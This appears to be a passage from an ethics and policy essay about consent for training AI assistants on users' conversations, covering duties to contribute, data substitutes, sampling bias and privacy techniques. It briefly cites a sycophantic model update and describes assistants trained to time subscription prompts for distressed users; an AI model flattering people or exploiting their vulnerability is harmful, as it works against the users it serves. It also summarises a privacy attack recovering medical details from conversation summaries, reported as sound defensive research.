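This objection does not defeat the narrower premise that it is wrong to use people's feelings to build something that exploits their weaknesses for someone else's benefit. A nurse uses what she learns about patients to care for them, whereas a company may use the same knowledge against its customers' interests, possibly without intending to. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people by their vulnerabilities without anyone having to name them. For example, engineers might see only that a certain kind of reply keeps people subscribed.

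Suppose someone cries while talking to a voice assistant, and the company keeps the recording. In one case, the company uses it to train the assistant to recognise when a person may be thinking of suicide, ask about it directly and connect them with a crisis line. In the other, the company uses it to train the assistant to recognise when a lonely person is most likely to pay, and to offer them a subscription to continue the conversation. The recording, the engineers, the privacy policy and the removal of names are the same in both cases.

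Most people would probably judge the subscription prompt to be much worse. If they are right, the use itself matters morally, because the two cases don't differ in any of Nissenbaum's original five features. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues never compared two uses of the same conversation with everything else held constant, so its results don't show that people would see little difference.

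The company still needs to ask, even though its purpose is good. A friend who reads your diary because they fear for your life has the excuse of an emergency, but the company is training a model to help other people later, so it has time to ask. If the person would gladly agree, the company loses very little by asking. Not asking is a real but fairly small wrong, and it would be strange to describe it in the same terms as the subscription case.

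To get valid consent for the prompt, the company would have to tell users that it wants to learn when to sell subscriptions to people who are crying. Few would agree to that. Even if one person did, their consent would not protect the next lonely customer, who sees the prompt at a moment when it is hard to refuse.

The company could use the same model to recognise distress for the crisis line and to time the sales prompt, much as Crisis Text Line's transcripts helped Loris build customer service software. Someone who agrees to the first use therefore needs a binding limit on what the company may do with the trained model. Even if subscriptions pay for the crisis feature, as the company might reply, it can sell them without timing the prompt for when someone is crying.

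### Do users owe their conversations?

On the other side is an argument that refusing to contribute is unfair:

1. Safer models benefit everyone, including people who refuse to contribute.
2. Developers need users' conversations to make models safer.
3. Contributing costs each user little.
4. People who benefit from a shared effort should do their part when it costs them little.
5. So users have some duty to contribute, and those who refuse free-ride on the rest.

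Bioethicists have debated a similar claim about medical research. In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer defend a duty to take part but reject the charge that people who refuse are free-riding. Their example of a free-rider is a man who wants a speed hump but won't help pay for it, which leaves his neighbours with a larger bill. Refusing to join a drug trial doesn't add to the burden on its participants. Opting out of chatbot training doesn't normally add to other users' burden either, so it is wrong to call it free-riding.

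Their own argument is that medical knowledge is a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and it is impractical to keep anyone from benefiting. They compare taking part in research to replacing a worn-out catalytic converter, which helps keep the air clean even though it does not make anyone else's converter cheaper. They conclude that people should take part unless they have a good reason not to.

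An assistant is not a public good, because the company can charge for it and close people's accounts, but some effects of making it safer are public goods. If a model refuses to help someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients benefit whether or not they have ever used it. Published safety findings are also a public good. Schaefer and colleagues accept that private companies can provide public goods, but they do not count unreleased results. A duty to contribute would therefore be strongest for safety research that a company publishes, and weak or absent for work on making an assistant more charming. The second premise also needs better evidence, since published experiments have not established how much developers would lose by not using the most personal conversations.

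Even if users had a duty to share their conversations, the company would still need their consent. Schaefer and colleagues imagine a woman who has often borrowed a man's tools and ought to lend him hers. He still may not take them without her agreement. Similarly, the company would be wrong to train on a conversation after the user refused, even if the user should have agreed.

Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, go further and argue that this duty can justify using identifiable health records without consent, even when researchers could easily ask. They reason that reusing a record does not interfere with anyone's body and that good security keeps the risk low. This is the best argument for a company that wants to train without asking, but its conditions are strict. The proposal covers only records from public health systems,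 which public money helped to create. Researchers must be free to publish, and nobody may use patents to restrict use of the results. The public should be able to see which studies an ethics committee approved or refused, and to search a list of the approved ones. Training a commercial model on private logs and keeping it proprietary would not qualify. Even within public health care, Ballantyne and Schaefer consider the loss of public trust the greatest obstacle to their proposal.

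Others base the duty on rescue. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply the duty of easy rescue to health records. In the standard example, someone who can save a drowning child by getting their trousers muddy must do so. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that this is a duty to prevent harm, and that it does not oblige anyone to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing. By this standard, using conversations to improve suicide prevention might count as rescue, but using them to give an AI a more pleasant tone would not.

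Ploug also argues that people may choose how to meet a general duty to help others. A state can tax them because money is impersonal, but a health record reveals something about its owner and serves a more specific purpose, so the owner should decide what that purpose is. Ploug adds that research without consent also reduces trust. In studies he cites, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health care staff because they worried about privacy. If chatbot users did the same, they would get worse advice and the company would get worse data.

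Ploug's claim that people share responsibility for what others do with their data is less persuasive for AI training, where one conversation among millions changes almost nothing. But his case for letting people choose how their data is used does not depend on that claim. Someone might want their conversations to help prevent suicides but not to help sell subscriptions, and a single switch for "improving the model" does not let them allow one use and refuse the other.

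Schaefer and colleagues would object that people can't excuse themselves from one duty by doing good elsewhere. Giving to charity, they note, does not cancel a duty to recycle. But a chatbot user can contribute to safety in other ways, such as reporting a dangerous answer or writing test conversations, without sharing conversations from their own worst moments.

Tissue left over from medical tests is perhaps the closest parallel to old chat logs, because it already exists and using it carries little risk. The Hastings Center's *Is There a Duty to Participate in Biospecimen Research* calls research on such tissue in many ways the perfect case for a duty to take part, but is sceptical of that duty even there. It argues that researchers clearly have an obligation to seek justice in their work, while it is controversial whether participants do. A company that says its users have a duty to contribute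 should first show that it has met its own duty, for example by publishing what it learns and keeping the data out of advertising.

The duty would also fall unevenly, because people in distress have the conversations that are hardest to replace. Schaefer and colleagues face the same problem with sick people, and compare them to witnesses of a crime, who have to testify because of where they happened to be. But they accept that an excessive burden overrides the duty. The person in conversation B could refuse because they don't want strangers to read about a new diagnosis, and that seems a good enough reason. The programmer in conversation A would find it harder to justify refusing to share an error message for published research on safer code. The user in conversation C may have a duty too, but cannot fulfill it by sharing the friend's messages.

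## Which training signals would remain under stricter consent rules

How many conversations developers can train on depends on the consent rule. Under opt-out for everything, a company may train on any chat unless the user has refused. Most consumer assistants work roughly like this today, although the European rulings on sensitive data make it hard to justify for chats like conversation B. Under explicit consent for sensitive chats, the company needs a clear yes for conversation B but may use conversation A unless the programmer objects. The Belgian authority's decision comes closest to this rule. Under opt-in for all chats, the company also has to ask before using conversation A.

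| Training signal | Opt-out for everything | Explicit consent for sensitive chats | Opt-in for all chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred emotion | Yes, unless the user refuses | Ordinary chats unless the user refuses; sensitive ones only with a yes | Only from users who agree |
| Follow-up corrections | Yes, unless the user refuses | Ordinary chats unless the user refuses; sensitive ones only with a yes | Only from users who agree |
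| Deliberate ratings | Yes, unless the user refuses | Yes, but the tap does not release a sensitive chat | Only from users who agree; the tap is not agreement |
| Donated conversations | Yes | Yes, with explicit consent for sensitive ones | Yes |
| Paid raters | Yes, on users' chats or invented ones | Yes, on ordinary or invented chats | Yes, on consenting users' chats or invented ones |
| AI feedback against written principles | Yes, on users' chats or invented ones | Yes, on ordinary or invented chats | Yes, on consenting users' chats or invented ones |
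| Simulated users | Yes, and they may learn from users' chats | Yes, and they may learn from ordinary chats | Yes, and they may learn from consenting users' chats |
| Automatically checked tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules removes a type of signal altogether. They change whose conversations supply it and make companies rely more on substitutes. Some of those substitutes also work better when developed using real chats. The rules don't solve the friend's problem in conversation C, because the user's consent doesn't cover her messages.

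### Donated conversations

A donor hands over a conversation for training on purpose, knowing what it contains. Public collections such as WildChat give an idea of what a fairly small stock of conversations can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which the user had written at least one follow-up. Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of one) in the old reply, then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added. The training signal for each token is

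A = log [ π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation) ]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet". The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Given that complaint, the words after "YES" become less likely, so A is negative for them and training discourages them.

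Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the other tests did not fall. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult programming and maths questions. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained about a point. Most of these gains are modest, but 14,000 conversations is very few for a large company. If one in a thousand of a service's 100 million users donated a single conversation, the company would have 100,000. So strict consent rules would not necessarily leave developers short of training data.

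A representative collection is harder to get. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through an automated tool that showed them only summaries and totals. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and that some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Donors may also hold back their most painful conversations. A company could ask for specific kinds of conversation, perhaps through a patients' organisation, but it would still see only what people were willing to share.

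### Paid raters

Paid raters compare replies or hold conversations to produce training data. Because they agree beforehand, a company can record data it could hardly justify collecting from ordinary users. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) hired 59 workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They recorded the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to track which parts of a reply they looked at. A reward model that used these signals was 64% accurate, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. Developers can therefore still study involuntary reactions under an opt-in rule, at least in people who know they are being recorded.

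But paid raters usually have nothing at stake. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop. One task was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The participants could judge whether the assistant was efficient, but a wrong date would not have disrupted anyone's travel.

For conversation B, a company could pay people who have had depression to compare replies. It would need their explicit consent, since taking part reveals something about their health, and it should offer support in case the work upsets them. They would probably recognise that the brisk list was unkind. But they would be judging from memory, and the same reply may feel different in the week of a diagnosis.

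### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person so that an assistant can practise conversations over several turns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this practice helps with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the two language models that scored each conversation from 0 to 10. One simulator was an ordinary model told to act like a user. Another was the same model, trained further on what real users had written in WildChat.

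In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat-trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the other trained assistant.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when each simulated conversation opened with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the researchers also gave the simulator personas, such as an impatient user. The WildChat-trained simulator raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player made little difference, but a larger WildChat-trained simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. The best substitute for real users was therefore trained on a large collection of real users' messages. Under an opt-in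 rule, a company could build such a collection only from the chats of people who had agreed.

Role-playing models are poor stand-ins for real users partly because they are too easy to deal with. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. Instructions to be brief changed the averages, but a classifier could still reliably tell the two apart. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users are more easily satisfied and give much more positive feedback, which makes it hard to test how a chatbot handles complaints. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled human participants. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the assistant made a mistake, the simulators tended to change course quietly instead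 of objecting. They rarely produce realistic anger or frustration, the reactions a developer would most need to replace under a strict consent rule.

Training on real messages does not always fix this. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on real users' messages, scored 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' test, below most general-purpose models, although *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that it generally reflected real behaviour more closely. UserLM-8B is a small model, and the test's customer service tasks were unlike the open-ended chats it was trained on. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed it.

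A developer could not use even a better simulator to find out whether a reply comforts people. The simulator might answer a gentle message with "that's the first thing that has helped in days", but only because such sentences tend to follow such messages in its training data. If it wrongly predicts what comforts people, the assistant will learn the same mistake.

### AI feedback and automatic checks

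With AI feedback, people write principles, and a model judges which of two replies follows them better. One principle might be not to imply that an ill person isn't trying. The model's judgments are the training signal, so no user's reaction is needed.

AI feedback depends on how well the model judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of answers from a smaller model, only one of which fixed a planted fault. Gemini chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could also have fixed the fault without help, but 72.2% of the time when it would have needed feedback to do so. AI feedback therefore seems least reliable where a person's complaint would add most. Models can also misjudge how a conversation feels to the person in it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale.

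The company also has to know what to write in the principles. A model can apply a rule against giving brisk lists to people with depression, but the company first has to learn that such lists hurt them. It could learn this, and many similar lessons, from doctors, published research, or interviews with a few dozen consenting users, without needing millions of chats.

Automatic checks work where a computer can test the result. A program can run code, compare a calculation with the known answer, or inspect a database after the assistant has changed an order. These checks could replace most of what a developer would learn from conversation A. Suh and colleagues' results support this, since the assistant trained with realistic simulated users did better in creative writing, role-play and editing, but not significantly so in maths or coding.

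A check measures only what its designer specified. The customer service tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study came from τ-bench, a test that gives an assistant credit only if the database ends up exactly as expected. This score was largely unrelated to how participants rated the service. For example, an assistant can exchange a pair of shoes correctly after asking the customer the same question four times. The score can also be wrong about whether the assistant succeeded, because a customer may be satisfied with a solution the designer did not foresee.

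### Who is missing from the data

Stricter consent rules also change which users are in the data. Suppose a chatbot has a million users with one conversation each, and 60% are satisfied. The company can always tell correctly whether a user was satisfied, but only if it may use that user's chat.

Under an opt-out rule, 10% refuse, and only 40% of those who refuse are satisfied. Among the remaining 90%, the share who are satisfied is

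(60 − 10 × 0.40) / 90 = 56 / 90 = 62.2%

Under an opt-in rule, 5% agree, and 70% of them are satisfied. The company would conclude that 70% of all its users are satisfied, which is 10 points too high. In general, the error is

share missing × (satisfaction of those included − satisfaction of those missing)

Under the opt-out, the error is 0.10 × (62.2 − 40), or 2.2 points. Under the opt-in, it is 0.95 × (70 − 59.5), or 10 points. The formula does not include the number of users, so with ten million users the company would have ten times as many chats but would still be off by 10 points.

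Alternatively, the company could pick 2,000 users at random and pay them to share a conversation. If everyone accepts, the only error is chance, and its usual size (the standard error) is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000) = 0.011, or about 1.1 points

| Source of chats | Chats | Expected result | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 900,000 | 62.2% | 0.05 points | +2.2 points |
| Opt-in | 50,000 | 70% | 0.2 points | +10 points |
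| Paid random sample, everyone accepts | 2,000 | 60% | 1.1 points | None |
| Paid random sample, half accept | 2,000 | 63% | 1.1 points | +3 points |

The accuracy of a paid sample depends heavily on who accepts the offer. The last row assumes that the company keeps inviting people until 2,000 accept, and that 63% of those who accept are satisfied, compared with 57% of those who decline. Under these assumptions, the paid sample is less accurate than the opt-out data. Payment may attract people with spare time but do little to persuade those who want to keep a conversation private. The example also assumes that payment does not change what people write or how they judge the replies, so the company should ask for conversations from before the offer.

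The opt-out and opt-in figures are equally open to challenge. People who refuse training may be satisfied programmers who care about privacy, and the bias would then be in the opposite direction. The direction in which consent skews health data varies between studies, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own users.

Measuring satisfaction also takes fewer conversations than training a model. Two thousand would be too few for much post-training, but they could show how far a larger opt-in collection differs from users as a whole. The company could then give underrepresented groups more weight, but only if the collection includes some people from each group. If nobody with a new diagnosis opts in, the company would have to recruit such people directly.

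### Do privacy-preserving methods still use personal data?

Some technical methods let a company learn from users while revealing less about them. Any method that still processes personal data needs a legal basis, although the added privacy may help the company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest.

In federated learning, the training data stay on people's devices. A server sends each device a copy of the model, and the device trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server combines the changes from many devices and repeats the process. AEPD's *Federated Learning* (2025), which Spain's data protection authority produced with the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, explains that the training on each device still needs a legal basis if it uses personal data. The changes and the finished model may not be anonymous, because attackers can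 sometimes work out from them what was in the training data. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the British government's technology adoption unit, makes a similar point and suggests combining federated learning with differential privacy.

Federated learning suits a phone keyboard, where the text can stay on the phone. It offers much less for a large assistant that runs on the company's servers, because the company has to receive each message to answer it.

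Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a system releases. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

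The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the output whether the record was in the data. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, an output that has a 1% chance of appearing without conversation B has at most a 2.7% chance of appearing with it. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 1.1%. When each record is a single conversation, someone with 50 conversations in the data has much weaker protection, because their combined ε can be 50 times as large.

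Urania, a Google system, uses this definition to summarise what people ask chatbots. It groups similar conversations, adds random noise to the grouping and the counts, and writes each summary from common keywords instead of from the chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for AI-generated images. The guarantee covers only the summaries. To produce them, the system processes every conversation, and a language model reads a sample to choose the keywords.

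Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, which makes it easier to argue that the finished model is anonymous, but the training still uses the chats. Differential privacy also does not prevent group harm like that in the Havasupai case, because a model can still learn which tone keeps people with depression talking.

Anthropic Insights, the tool used in the pilot to analyse how people use Claude, has no such formal guarantee. It was originally called Clio. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the topic is, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar answers, discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and has a model summarise each remaining group. Another check removes summaries that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations,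 the team found no private data in the final summaries.

Other researchers doubt that these layers are enough. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they tested in a local copy of the system. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but extremely difficult. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists it hired at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

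Simple precautions reduce leaks of identifying details, but they also reduce what can be published. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted identifying strings in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted the conversations leaked a string in 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained one. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and masking identifiers stopped every leak that the test could detect, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. People with unusual problems are more likely to be in the groups left out.

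The summaries may be anonymous even though the chats are not. EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treats data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identifiable person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. An outside researcher who sees only summaries might therefore hold no personal data. Anthropic does hold personal data, because Claude reads the original conversations on its servers. The draft guidelines were open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

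Another approach bases the reward on how a conversation goes instead of what people say. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, collected about 2,100 conversations from paid participants, who rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The researchers measured features such as pauses, the number of turns, how often the assistant repeated itself, and how far the conversation drifted from the participant's goal. A model using only these features was 68.2% accurate at predicting which of two conversations a participant had preferred. A language model that read the full transcripts was 70.0% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80.2%.

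Gooding and Grefenstette call the method "inherently privacy-preserving", which is too strong. To measure repetition and drift, the system converts every turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it processes everything the person wrote, including any diagnosis they mentioned. Even a version that used only pauses and turn counts would process personal data if the company could link them to an account. That version would at least keep contractors from reading the text and let the company delete the transcript sooner.

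The researchers tested how well these features predict satisfaction, but did not train an assistant on them. The features also don't show why people behave as they do. A long pause in conversation B could mean that the person was crying or had gone to make tea. The 12-point gain from adding the transcript suggests that a company would still want transcripts.

### Monitoring distressed users without training on them

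A serious objection to consent rules is that they could make assistants less safe for the people the rules are meant to protect. If distressed users rarely agree to share their chats, a developer might not notice that an update has made its assistant dismissive or led it to encourage self-harm. In the opt-in example, unhappy users are largely missing from the data. OpenAI noticed the problem with its sycophantic update partly because staff were watching user feedback.

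This objection supports monitoring conversations, which is different from training on them. A company monitors conversations to learn how its current model affects people, and the result is a count, a warning or a report that someone has to act on. Training uses conversations to change the model's parameters. A law can require consent for training and still allow monitoring for harm under strict conditions.

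Companies can already study users' feelings without training on them. In an Anthropic pilot, University of Oxford researchers used the company's tool to examine how people felt in about 250,000 Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The cause is unclear, since cheerful users may also draw warmer replies. But a company could still compare such figures before and after an update, and investigate if distress rose.

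These summaries have weaknesses as a safety tool. Anthropic warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one even where nothing went wrong, and that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues. Because the system drops small groups, it may also miss severe harms that affect only a few people. A company therefore needs other sources too, such as a button for reporting harmful replies and interviews with people who agree to discuss their experience. Anthropic interviews study participants and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

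Monitoring still processes sensitive data, so in the EU it faces the same difficulty under Article 9 as a filter that looks for mentions of illness in order to remove them. Lawmakers could resolve this, because Article 9 lets EU or national law permit the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A law on monitoring could define which harms companies may look for, limit how long they keep flagged chats, and require them to report serious findings to an authority. Without such limits, companies could cite safety to justify reading every chat.

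The law would also have to stop companies from training on monitored chats. Anthropic, for instance, may train on conversations that its systems have flagged for safety review. Under a strict consent rule, an exception like that would affect the wrong people, because a system that looks for signs of crisis will flag distressed users most often. The company may need examples to train the detector itself, but it can get them from volunteers or write them.

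For conversation B, if the count of complaints about brisk advice was high, staff could write a principle about it and pay people who have had depression to compare the old replies with new ones. After the next release, staff could check whether complaints had become less common. Unless the person in conversation B later agreed to contribute it, the company would lose that person's account of which reply helped, and the new model might be a little less kind.
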